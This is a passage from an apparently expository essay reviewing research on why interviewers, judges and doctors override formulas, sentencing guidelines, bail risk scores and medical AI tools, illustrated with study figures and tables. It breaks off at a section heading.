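Highhouse traces the preference to two beliefs. The first is that nearly perfect prediction is possible, so every bad hire must be somebody's mistake. A formula's published correlation shows that it makes errors, but nobody knows how often an interviewer is wrong, so people can still hope that interviewers predict almost perfectly. The second is that people become expert at judging character through experience. Both beliefs would lead an interviewer to reject a formula even without a pleasant feeling to protect, though a strong sense of knowing each candidate would help sustain them.

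Many people also think that scores can't capture a person and that someone has to judge the applicant as a whole. In 2003, Supreme Court Justice Sandra Day O'Connor objected to a University of Michigan admissions system as "a nonindividualized, mechanical one". Some assessors claim more specifically that the meaning of one trait depends on the others, so ambition might be good in a careful person and dangerous in a careless one. Highhouse replies that convincing real examples are hard to find, and cites the graduate admissions committee that Dawes studied. The part of the committee's ratings that a weighted sum could reproduce correlated .25 with the students' later success. The rest, which would include any special insight into individuals, correlated .01.

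But a correlation may not reflect everything that matters. Dana and colleagues, who recommend dropping unstructured interviews, concede that the usual argument against overrides treats all errors as equally costly. If one disastrous hire costs as much as 20 ordinary mistakes, an interviewer who prevents one can make 19 more ordinary mistakes and still save the firm money. They doubt that interviewers can spot disasters without many false alarms, but their experiments on grades couldn't test this. People may also want applicants to have an individual hearing because it seems fairer, whether or not it improves predictions.

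Interviewers also overrate their own questions. In the three studies in *The illusion of validity*, people rated interview questions they had written as more valid than other people rated the same questions, because the effort of writing them raised their opinion of the questions without making them better.

Interviewers may also care how their decisions look to others. In *The Effects of Autonomy in Mechanical Prediction on Perceived Stakeholder Perceptions*, Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022) asked 269 people with hiring experience to predict the job performance of 40 applicants from two test scores and an interview rating. Some had to use a formula's predictions unchanged, while others could adjust the predictions or choose the formula's weights. Those with some say expected others to see them as more in control, by 0.96 of a standard deviation, and as more competent, by 0.77. They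 were only slightly less afraid of seeming replaceable, and that difference of 0.14 could be chance. So interviewers may care more about looking skilled than about keeping their jobs, although the participants were online workers imagining how others would see them.

### Leaving interviewers some say

The same experiment measured what this freedom costs. The last column gives the percent concordant.

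| How people made the predictions | Correlation with performance | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment | .16 | 55% |
| Adjusted the formula's predictions | .28 | 59% |
| Chose the formula's weights | .31 | 60% |
| Used the formula unchanged | .36 | 62% |

Accuracy varied little among people who chose their own weights, as Dawes's work on crude weights would suggest. Adjusting the predictions reduced accuracy more, but was still much better than unaided judgment. Suppose every interviewer would accept a formula with weights of their own choosing, and anyone who refuses a fixed formula relies on judgment alone. On these figures, the fixed formula then gives better results only if at least about three-quarters of interviewers accept it. The threshold is about 60% if the alternative is letting them adjust the predictions.

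Nobody in this experiment could refuse the formula, so there are no acceptance rates. The researchers asked only whether people would use their method in future. Those who had some say were more willing by 0.28 of a standard deviation, but the plausible range ran from zero to 0.56.

*The Autonomy-Validity Dilemma in Mechanical Judgment Procedures* (Neumann, Niessen and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger effect in two earlier studies of predicting first-year grades, with 150 and 192 students. Students were more willing to use a rule whose weights they chose than a fixed one, by 0.54 and 0.81 of a standard deviation, but the fixed rule was always more accurate. Bohlen's team found in 2025 that people actually choose an adjustable model more often, but the task was forecasting bicycle rentals.

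Some remedies try to change the person rather than the rule. In *Education Increases Decision-rule Use*, Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues (2022) showed people a short video on why rules predict better. Viewers followed the rule more closely and became more accurate, but the gain in accuracy was gone a month later. Paying people for accuracy slightly increased their use of the rule, whereas in the baseball research the more motivated people had used it less. In the studies of interview questions, people liked structured questions more when they could pick some from a prepared list, and an employer could easily offer interviewers the same choice.

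Kuncel and colleagues don't expect firms to give up judgment. In a 1987 survey they cite, only 2% of people assessing individual candidates used purely mechanical methods, while almost half mixed them with judgment. They suggest using a formula to narrow the pool to the last few candidates, limiting how much assessors can change its scores, and requiring written reasons for any change so the firm can check them later.

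Kahneman's army interview goes further towards satisfying the interviewer. The fourth prediction is about leaving people some judgment, and the closing score let interviewers make a complete one. They could still imagine the soldier and settle on a number that felt right, but only after recording the evidence piece by piece, so the feeling was based on that evidence. In the 2018 conversation, Kahneman still wanted chief executives to have "an intuitive certainty" before they acted.

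Giving the interviewer's closing score a fixed weight also limits the damage an unreliable feeling can do. In the army, the formula combined that score with the others, so an interviewer who disliked a recruit couldn't simply reject him. A manager who overrides a hiring test replaces its result with their own judgment. Adjusting a prediction gives a manager less influence than overriding it, but more than a fixed weight would. None of the hiring experiments tested a closing score with a fixed weight.

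Kahneman's army story is weak evidence that letting interviewers give a closing score made them accept the formula. The interviewers were soldiers and would presumably have had to use it anyway. He describes a single case, with no comparison group that went without the closing score, and he doesn't report how the interviewers felt about the formula afterwards.

Scoring traits separately might have changed their attitude even without the closing score. Inbar, Cone and Gilovich (*People's Intuitions About Intuitive Insight and Intuitive Choice*, 2010) had students rate 25 decisions, from ordering dessert to choosing a college. The more a decision seemed to proceed step by step, the more they thought it called for reason rather than intuition (a correlation of .82). An interviewer who has scored six traits in order may come to think hiring calls for calculation. A firm could separate the two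 effects by having all interviewers score traits but asking only half for a closing score that counts. It could then compare how many in each half keep to the formula when they are free to drop it.

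## Judges, sentencing guidelines and bail risk scores

Federal judges in the United States hold office for life and are much harder to command than Kahneman's army interviewers. Even so, from 1987 to 2005 the law required them to sentence offenders by a table. More recently, many American courts have given judges a score that predicts how a defendant will behave before trial, but judges are free to ignore it.

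The demand for the sentencing table came from a federal judge, Marvin Frankel, who in 1973 called judges' "almost wholly unchecked and sweeping powers" over sentences "terrifying and intolerable". Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, cites a 1974 study in which one judge would have imprisoned a defendant for three years and another would have imprisoned the same defendant for twenty. In 1984 Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act, which created the United States Sentencing Commission to write guidelines that would make sentences for similar crimes more alike. At least three of the commission's seven voting members had to be federal judges.

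### How the table works

Under the guidelines, a judge works out an offence level from 1 to 43, based on the facts of the crime, and a criminal history category from I (little or no record) to VI. A table gives a range of months for each combination. The top of a range can exceed the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever is greater.

Robbery, for example, starts at level 20. Robbing a bank adds 2 levels, having a gun adds 5, and accepting responsibility, usually by pleading guilty, subtracts 3.

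| Crime, with a guilty plea | Offence level | Range in category I | Range in category VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank robbery without a gun | 19 | 30–37 months | 63–78 months |
| Bank robbery with a gun | 24 | 51–63 months | 100–125 months |

A judge could choose any sentence within the range, but leaving it was hard. The Heritage Foundation's *Sentencing in a Post-Booker World* explains that a judge first had to find a circumstance the Commission had not adequately considered, a legal version of the broken-leg exception, and that courts set a very high standard for this. Many judges objected that the table left out too much about the offender. Under the guidelines, an offender's education, work record and family ties were not ordinarily reasons to leave the range.

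The mandatory guidelines ended because they violated the right to a jury trial, not because judges complained about them. If a jury convicted a first offender of bank robbery and the judge then decided that there was probably a gun, the lowest sentence in the range rose from 30 months to 51. *Implementing 18 U.S.C. § 3553(a)(6) After Booker* (2006) explains that in *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court objected to requiring longer sentences because of facts that a judge had found on the balance of the evidence and that no jury had found beyond reasonable doubt. The Court made the guidelines advisory, so judges still have to calculate the range but can depart from it. In 2007 the Court made departures harder to overturn on appeal and let judges depart because they disagreed with the Commission's policy. Congress could have written a new system, but *Booker v. United States and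 Its Place in the History* notes that it never did.

### Differences between judges before and after Booker

Many federal courthouses assign cases to judges at random, so judges in the same building see similar offenders. Lasting differences in their average sentences must therefore come from the judges. Yang reports that James Anderson and his colleagues used this fact to study 25 cities. They found that the expected difference between two judges' sentences fell from 4.9 months just before the guidelines to 3.9 months in the first years under them.

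Yang then studied federal sentences from 2000 to 2009. Before *Booker*, a judge one standard deviation harsher than average gave sentences 2.6 months longer than the average judge's. After the 2007 rulings, the difference was 5.3 months. If judges' severity is normally distributed, the expected gap between two judges picked at random is 2/√π, or 1.13, standard deviations. This conversion puts the two studies on the same scale.

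| Period | Guidelines | Expected gap between two judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–87 | Not yet in use | 4.9 months |
| 1988–93 | Mandatory | 3.9 months |
| 2000 to *Booker* | Mandatory | 2.9 months |
| After the 2007 rulings, to 2009 | Advisory | 6.0 months |

The studies used different courts and methods, so comparing rows within each study is safer than reading the column as one series. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the mandatory guidelines reduced noise and the advisory ones let it return. Yang cites a study of ten Boston judges in which some went below the guideline range as often after *Booker* as before, in about 16% of cases, while others began doing so in as many as 53%.

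In *Did Booker Increase Disparity?*, Starr (2024) calls the evidence that *Booker* was the cause unpersuasive. In the published version of the article, Yang (2014) also found that disparities had doubled, but attributed part of the problem to prosecutors, who seemed to decide whether to bring charges with a mandatory minimum sentence partly according to which judge had the case. Judges were also never the main influence on sentences. In one study, they accounted for 2.32% of the variation before the guidelines and 1.24% under them. But these methods measure only average severity, so they miss the disagreement between two judges who are equally harsh overall when one is harsher on drug dealers and the other on fraudsters.

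The fourth prediction is that people will accept a rule that leaves them some judgment, and the advisory guidelines are close to that. In a 2010 survey of federal trial judges, 75% said the advisory system best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and 3% preferred the mandatory one. The survey doesn't show whether these judges valued reaching their own conclusions or thought many of the ranges were wrong. Yang also found that judges appointed after *Booker* followed the guidelines less closely than those who had worked under the mandatory system. Sieck and Arkes suggested that people may keep using an equation because they have grown used to it, and something similar may explain why the earlier appointees stayed closer to the guidelines.

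Sentencing data can show how much judges disagree, but not whether the guidelines table was more accurate than they were, because no later event shows whether 30 or 40 months was the right sentence. Bail decisions come closer to a test of accuracy, because courts can record whether a released defendant returns.

### What an algorithm could do with bail

After an arrest, a judge or magistrate decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. Some defendants leave on a promise to return, some must first deposit money (cash bail), and some stay in jail. The main worries are that a released defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime.

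In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York City cases to predict how defendants would behave if released. Nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved, and the researchers couldn't assume they would have acted like released defendants with the same record, since the judge may have seen something worrying that the data left out.

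Their solution relied on differences in leniency between judges with similar cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers know how everyone released by either judge behaved. From the lenient judge's 90, they remove the 10 with the highest predicted risk, as if the algorithm had jailed them, and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved.

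By this method, the algorithm could have cut crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without more crime. It could have done so while also reducing racial disparities. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that the judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people accused of something minor and were too strict with low-risk people accused of something serious. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from all levels of risk, not just the next riskiest. An algorithm trained to copy the judges' decisions did better than the judges, as Dawes's models of individual judges had done in predicting students' grades.

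The New York algorithm never decided a real case. Courts mostly use simpler scores, which add up points for a few facts about age and criminal record. The review reports that six such scores had an "area under the curve" between .64 and .73. This means that when one defendant goes on to misbehave and another doesn't, the scores rank the first as riskier 64% to 73% of the time. These scores are far from perfect, so the fifth prediction implies that judges will still resist them.

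### Scores in Virginia, Wisconsin and Utah

Virginia began giving judges a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But in the version published in 2024, they reported no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment, because judges systematically departed from the recommendations. Judges also used the score less over time.

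Young offenders reoffend more often, so their youth raises their risk scores. Judges tended to be more lenient to them than the recommendations based on those scores. In a simulation where every judge followed the recommendations, fewer people went to prison, but slightly more people reoffended and young people's sentences became longer relative to other people's. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a lighter sentence may agree that the risk is high but think that someone so young deserves another chance. Judges also gave Black offenders longer sentences than recommended, which is harder to defend.

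In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a score that uses age and eight facts about criminal history. From 2017 to 2019, the officials who decide on bail saw the score and a recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases. In every case they had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) notes that defence lawyers sometimes told them about the defendant's job, family and time in the area.

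Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed the first 1,891 cases. Officials' decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when they didn't see it and in 25% when they did. Seeing it did not make their decisions more accurate. Following the recommendation in every case would probably have led to worse decisions than the officials made, because it was too often cash bail for people who would have behaved without it. Llama 3, a large language model given the same facts, also recommended cash bail too often, though today's models are much stronger.

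Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that 28% of defendants committed a new offence when officials had the score and 27% when they did not. They give two likely reasons for the similar rates. The score didn't separate risky defendants from safe ones very well in Dane County, and bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. Because the score was weak, officials who ignored it didn't give up much accuracy.

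*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests in a Utah trial of the same assessment, where judges were harsher than the score recommended. When the recommendation was release without bail, judges who hadn't seen it still required cash bail in about 80% of cases, and judges who had seen it did so in about 72%. The judges decided from paper files, without a hearing. Judges protecting themselves from blame might well err towards bail in this way, whether or not they felt sure of their decisions.

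### When an override helps

Grove and Meehl's point that only the disagreements matter also applies to bail. Suppose a score makes a recommendation in 1,000 cases, a judge overrides it in 100, and both are right in 630 of the 900 cases where they agree. In each of the other 100, exactly one of them is right.

| Overrides the judge gets right | Judge's correct decisions | Score's correct decisions |
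|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 670 | 690 |
| 50 of 100 | 680 | 680 |
| 60 of 100 | 690 | 670 |

Overriding the score helps only if the judge is right in more than 50 of those 100 cases. We can't determine this from the score's overall accuracy. In the last row, the score is right in 67% of all cases but only 40% of the ones the judge overrode, because the judge chose well when to override it.

A court usually can't fill in this table from its own records. Suppose 60 of the 100 overrides jailed people who would have been released under the score, and the other 40 released people who would have been jailed. If 28 of those 40 behaved well, the judge must have been right about at least 23 of the 60 in jail to be right more often than the score. The court can't check this, because nobody can observe how those 60 would have behaved if released.

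Releasing someone who then commits a crime and jailing someone harmless may not be equally bad mistakes. If the first is three times as bad, jailing 60 defendants is worthwhile as long as more than 15 of them would have committed a crime if released. A judge could therefore override a risk score because they weigh these mistakes differently, without claiming to predict crime any better than the score does.

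Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, separated judges' values from their skill using 37,855 cases handled by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. For each judge, they estimated how many released defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the score had determined whom to release, with the share released held the same. A judge who differed from the score only in strictness would match it on this measure. To estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, they compared misconduct between strict and lenient judges with similar cases, and extended the trend to a judge who released everybody.

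The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. On average, their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the score, and nearly 70% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. The estimates for individual judges are imprecise, and the 90% and 70% figures have margins of error, but the overall result held up when the researchers changed their assumptions or counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent crimes.

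The other 10% of judges beat the score. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did and had no more years of experience. Former police officers were less likely to be among them. The difference seemed to lie in how judges used information the score lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and money, while the others gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted more to irrelevant events. After one of their released defendants was arrested for a serious violent offence, they jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable fall in misconduct.

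Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test hired worse workers. The bail study shows that such an average can hide a minority who override well, in that case 10% of judges. A court could let those judges keep overriding the risk scores and restrict the others, but it would first have to identify them reliably, and most judges presumably think they belong to the 10%.

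### Good reasons to keep discretion

The best judges in that city are evidence for one argument for discretion, that a person may know something important that the score leaves out. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, they found the simple decision trees, made of a few yes-or-no questions, that best reproduced their decisions. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions fitted none of these trees. They read the records for a sample of those decisions and found a reason every time: a mistake in the data, a charge in another county, or a detail from the hearing that the database didn't include. These facts explain the decisions but don't prove that they were good.

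The same study weakens the argument that discretion gives each defendant individual treatment. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a small decision tree matched at least 85% of the decisions outside the unexplained group. Magistrates refused release without cash bail in 82.5% of all cases, though, so a rule that always refused would also do well. But when the researchers matched similar cases, a magistrate made the same decision 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. Much of what defendants experienced as individual attention may have been a magistrate applying a personal rule.

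Treating defendants as individuals also requires someone to listen to them. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, so defendants there would lose little chance to be heard if a score made the decision. The argument for individual treatment is much stronger at sentencing, where a judge may listen to the offender, the family and the victim before deciding the prison term.

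Someone also has to answer for the decision and correct it when the data are wrong. Manchanda and colleagues give this as a reason to keep judges, and say that errors in criminal records are common. But accountability doesn't always improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed.

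Fear of blame can also make judges follow a rule. In Kentucky, the economist Alex Albright compared cases in which bail judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. Recommendations to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that this happened even though the predictions of risk had not changed. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame for a mistake. This gives courts an easy way to reduce resistance without persuading judges that the score is accurate.

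Biased data are another reason to doubt risk scores. Most are based on arrests or convictions, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore trust predictions of missed court dates more than predictions of crime. Even with accurate data, if one group reoffends more often than another, a score generally can't give equal error rates for both groups and also make "high risk" mean the same thing in both, so someone has to choose between these kinds of fairness. But judges' discretion doesn't reliably correct bias. Only about a third of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study produced smaller racial gaps in release than the score, and in Virginia judges' departures worked against Black offenders.

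The last reason is that a judge may not be trying to predict. Sentences also serve to punish and deter, and *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that even the choice of what a score should predict is a value judgment. Imai and colleagues add that a risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released, but the judge also needs to know whether bail would change that. Requiring bail makes sense mainly for defendants who would offend without it but not with it. In Utah, whether judges did better with the score depended on how much weight the researchers gave to the burden of bail on defendants. The more weight they gave it, the better the score looked, because it made the judges less harsh.

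### Confidence or one of these reasons

None of these studies includes judges' own reports of how sure they felt when they overrode a score, so the studies can't show directly whether the signal of judgment completion led to the overrides. They can only make some explanations more likely than others.

In Virginia, the judges' treatment of young people suggests that they had aims other than prediction. That explanation works less well for the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, because the law there allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct. Fear of blame doesn't explain enough either, because a judge who was mainly afraid of a scandal would rarely release someone whom the score recommended detaining. These judges did so more than half the time, and these releases made up nearly half of all their overrides. Special knowledge can't be the main reason for the overrides, because so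 few of the judges beat the score.

Misplaced confidence could explain the rest. The judges had no reliable way to learn that their overrides were failing, since they never saw how the people they jailed would have behaved if released, so each judge could have gone on trusting a sense of having understood the case. But ordinary overconfidence would produce the same result even if judges took no pleasure in judging, and their overreaction to another defendant's crime looks more like alarm than satisfaction. Some judges may also have thought jail was too harsh for a minor charge, whatever the law said.

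Courts could learn more by asking judges who override a score to rate their certainty and write down the fact or aim behind the decision. Researchers could then compare the overrides at the same release rate, as Angelova and colleagues did. If judges are using knowledge that the score lacks, overrides that name a specific fact should be more accurate than the rest. If they are relying on a feeling of certainty, they should override most often when they feel surest, and those overrides should be no more accurate than the hesitant ones.

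## Doctors who decide before or after seeing the machine's answer

None of the court studies recorded how confident judges were or whether they had decided before seeing the score. Medical researchers can choose when a doctor sees the algorithm's answer, ask how confident the doctor is, and compare the doctor's and the algorithm's answers with an expert panel's view or a tissue sample. Their experiments can test the third prediction, that resistance is stronger once people have formed their own judgment. Some medical algorithms are more accurate than most of the doctors who use them, which helps in testing the fifth prediction, that resistance fades as an algorithm nears perfect accuracy.

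### Flags on dog X-rays

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested how the timing of an AI's answers affected 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist read 40 X-rays of dogs and said which of 33 findings were present. The AI gave a probability for each finding and marked those at 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then clicked a button to see the AI's and could revise their own.

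The eight radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. Where they had disagreed with the AI, they revised their answer about 5% of the time. When the AI flagged a finding, they reported it 65% of the time, compared with 71% for the radiologists who had seen the flag from the start.

This supports the third prediction, but the difference came mostly from minor findings. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 65% and 67%. The gap narrowed because the radiologists who saw the flags first followed them less on critical findings, not because the others followed them more. This doesn't match the earlier algebra, which implied that resistance should weaken as the stakes rise.

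Accuracy hardly differed. The AI matched an expert panel on 94% of findings, the radiologists who saw its answers first on 91%, and the others on 90%. These figures are hard to interpret because only 7% of the findings were present, so someone who always answered "absent" would have scored 93%. The researchers also looked separately at findings on which they expected experts to agree. When the AI was right about these, radiologists who saw its answers first were right 96% of the time and the others 94%. When it was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. With a gain of 2 points and a loss of 4, seeing the AI's answers first would raise overall accuracy if the AI were right more than two-thirds of the time. With so few radiologists, though, these differences could be due to chance.

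Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's results were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged. They wanted one 6% of the time, compared with 11% for those who saw the AI's results first. This fits the evidence that confidence in a choice weakens the effect of facts against it. But Fogliato and his co-authors point out that reopening a finished analysis takes effort, so a radiologist might leave an answer alone to avoid the work rather than because it felt complete.

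### A second opinion that copied the first

Doctors revised their answers much more readily in a trial of a language model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases from real patients and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. Twenty-seven doctors could consult the AI from the start. The other 43 first wrote their own answers using ordinary resources such as Google, then pasted them into the system. It replied with its own assessment and a comparison of the two, and the doctors kept or changed their answers. Graders who didn't know where an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

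Doctors averaged 75% before consulting the AI, 82% after getting its second opinion, and 85% when they saw its answer first. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that saw the AI's answer first scored about 9 points higher. The doctors who answered first were still willing to change their minds. After they saw the AI's opinion, their scores on those decisions rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

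The doctors had volunteered for a study of AI, and 91% said beforehand that they were open to using it for complex cases. The radiologists at Mars saw only a probability and a red triangle, whereas the doctors using GPT-4 received reasons and a critique of both sets of answers, and were invited to ask questions. Doctors may be able to learn from reasons even after they have reached a conclusion.

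The AI's answers also depended on whether it had already read the doctor's diagnoses. It was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view, but it often didn't. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of a doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had read them first, and 3% of the time when it had not. Agreement from an AI that has read the doctor's diagnoses can make the doctor more confident without adding evidence, and 97% of the doctors in this group said that the recommendations raised their confidence. A hospital could avoid the problem by running the AI on the case before the doctor types anything, and hiding its answer until the doctor has decided.

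### Why a more accurate reader didn't help

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) examined how doctors weigh an algorithm's answer against their own. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. For each possible condition, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's history, which the AI never used. Five chest specialists set the standard for a correct answer.

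The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its area under the curve, the measure researchers also used for the bail scores, was .85. Combining a radiologist's probability with the AI's in the ideal way would have raised this to .88, better than 86% of the radiologists.

When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, they moved their own about 18% closer to them. This did not make them more accurate on average, because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Their accuracy improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and fell when its probability was in the middle range. It also improved among radiologists who had been unsure and fell among those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. Seeing the patient's history, by contrast, cut their average error by 4%.

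Agarwal and colleagues explain the harm with a formula for how people update a probability. The odds of a condition are the chance that it is present divided by the chance that it is absent. The AI's answer has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that answer is if the condition is present than if it is absent. Then

log(new odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(old odds).

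Someone who updates correctly has *b* and *d* both equal to 1. The radiologists' *d* was close to 1 but their *b* was smaller, so they gave the AI's answer too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also treated the two as independent, although both were based on the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of a condition at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives an answer that is four times as likely when the condition is present as when it is absent. But the AI is largely responding to the same shadow, so for someone who has already seen the shadow, the likelihood ratio is only 1.25.

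| How the radiologist uses the AI's answer | Odds multiplied by | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight, allowing for the overlap | 1.25 | 24% |
| Half weight, allowing for the overlap | 1.12 | 22% |
| Half weight, ignoring the overlap | 2 | 33% |
| Full weight, ignoring the overlap | 4 | 50% |

The first row is correct. A radiologist who only underweights the AI, as in the second row, still ends up closer to the truth than before. The third row combines both mistakes. If this radiologist recommends follow-up whenever the chance is above 30%, the AI leads them to recommend it when they shouldn't. Persuading them to trust the AI fully would make matters worse, as the last row shows. Hiding the AI's answer until the radiologist has decided wouldn't correct this mistake. While radiologists make these errors, Agarwal and colleagues recommend leaving most cases either to a radiologist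 alone or to the AI alone.

The researchers don't say whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood how the AI worked. In a survey afterwards, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate, so distrust is an unlikely explanation. Wanting to protect their own judgment might explain why they gave the AI too little weight, but it can't explain why they counted the same evidence twice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that people in another experiment also gave AI advice too little weight.

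Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data from the same 227 radiologists to see who gained from the AI. Over 15 findings, average accuracy was 90.1% without it and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation. This compares people of equal accuracy, as Parker and Stone recommended, but it doesn't quite test the second prediction, because Martin's measure counts underconfidence and overconfidence as equally bad. When he used a measure that separated them, more overconfident radiologists still seemed to gain less, but the result could have been chance.

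### Correct advice that "did not feel right"

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, and its early signs are hard to see. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, asked 22 endoscopists (doctors who examine the gullet with a camera) to judge videos with and without an AI system that highlighted suspicious areas. The correct answers came from tissue samples. The table compares each doctor's answers to the same video with and without the system.

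| Doctor's answer without the system, then with it | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 629 | 50 |
| Right, wrong | 11 | 20 |
| Wrong, right | 86 | 5 |
| Wrong, wrong | 154 | 79 |

In 165 of the 1,034 comparisons (16%), the system was right and the doctor using it was wrong. In 154 of these, the doctor had also been wrong without the system. Doctors working alone were wrong in 240 cases where the system was right, and they reached the right answer with its help in only 86 of them.

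The doctors with the most experience of Barrett's oesophagus were more confident than the others, whether or not the AI was right. When they were initially wrong and the AI was right, they corrected themselves in 16 of 57 cases (28%), compared with 38% for the other doctors. This difference is in the direction the second prediction implies, but it may be due to chance because only a few of the doctors were experts.

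In interviews afterwards, doctors often couldn't give a specific reason for disregarding the system, and some said its advice "did not feel right". This is the most direct sign in any of these studies that lacking a sense of fit can lead a professional to reject good advice. But the doctors said this after the fact, and some had a more practical complaint, that the videos did not match the way they normally examine a patient.

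Other doctors disregard an algorithm for reasons that have little to do with fit. In *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm* (Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues, 2025), 200 general practitioners (GPs) in England read descriptions of nine patients who might have bowel cancer. For each patient, they said how likely they were to make an urgent referral and whether the risk was negligible, low, medium or high. They then saw an algorithm's estimate and a reminder of their own answers, which they could revise.

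GPs left their risk judgment unchanged 65% of the time and their referral answer unchanged 75% of the time. Some of these answers will have agreed with the algorithm already, and no GP saw the algorithm first, so the experiment can't show whether committing to an answer made GPs more stubborn. It does show why referrals changed less than risk judgments. The best predictor of referral was how much GPs thought referral benefits patients, and the algorithm did not significantly weaken the influence of such values. A GP who refers someone with a 1.5% risk may accept the figure and still think that missing a cancer is far worse than an unnecessary test.

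Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, surveyed 56 staff at two Danish emergency departments that use an AI tool to find fractures on X-rays. Of these, 46 preferred having the tool to working without it. When they didn't use it, 21 gave delays in getting its result as a reason, 14 a lack of trust in it, and 5 that they were already sure of the diagnosis. The result took eight minutes on average to appear, so staff who didn't wait would have decided before seeing it, like the radiologists who answered first, though nobody had planned it that way.

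Of 56 staff, 54 said the tool made them more confident when it found a fracture, but only 32 said so when it found none. This surprised Jul and colleagues, because developers usually design these tools to miss as few fractures as possible, even if that means more false alarms. That makes "no fracture" the more trustworthy answer. Staff may be thinking less about how often the tool is right than about what happens to the patient if it misses something.

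Some clinicians see making the decision as their job. For *Promoting the implementation of clinical decision support systems in primary care* (2025), Morton, Santillo and colleagues interviewed 23 clinicians about a system that recommends changes to asthma treatment. The clinicians welcomed its suggestions but wanted to be able to override them. One nurse found it strange for a tool to tell her team what to do, because "I think that's kind of our job". Another, with about 20 years' experience, said it hadn't influenced any of her decisions and would suit beginners better. Both remarks are closer to Sibony's "sense of agency" than to the satisfaction of completing a judgment.

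### Whether doctors resist better machines less

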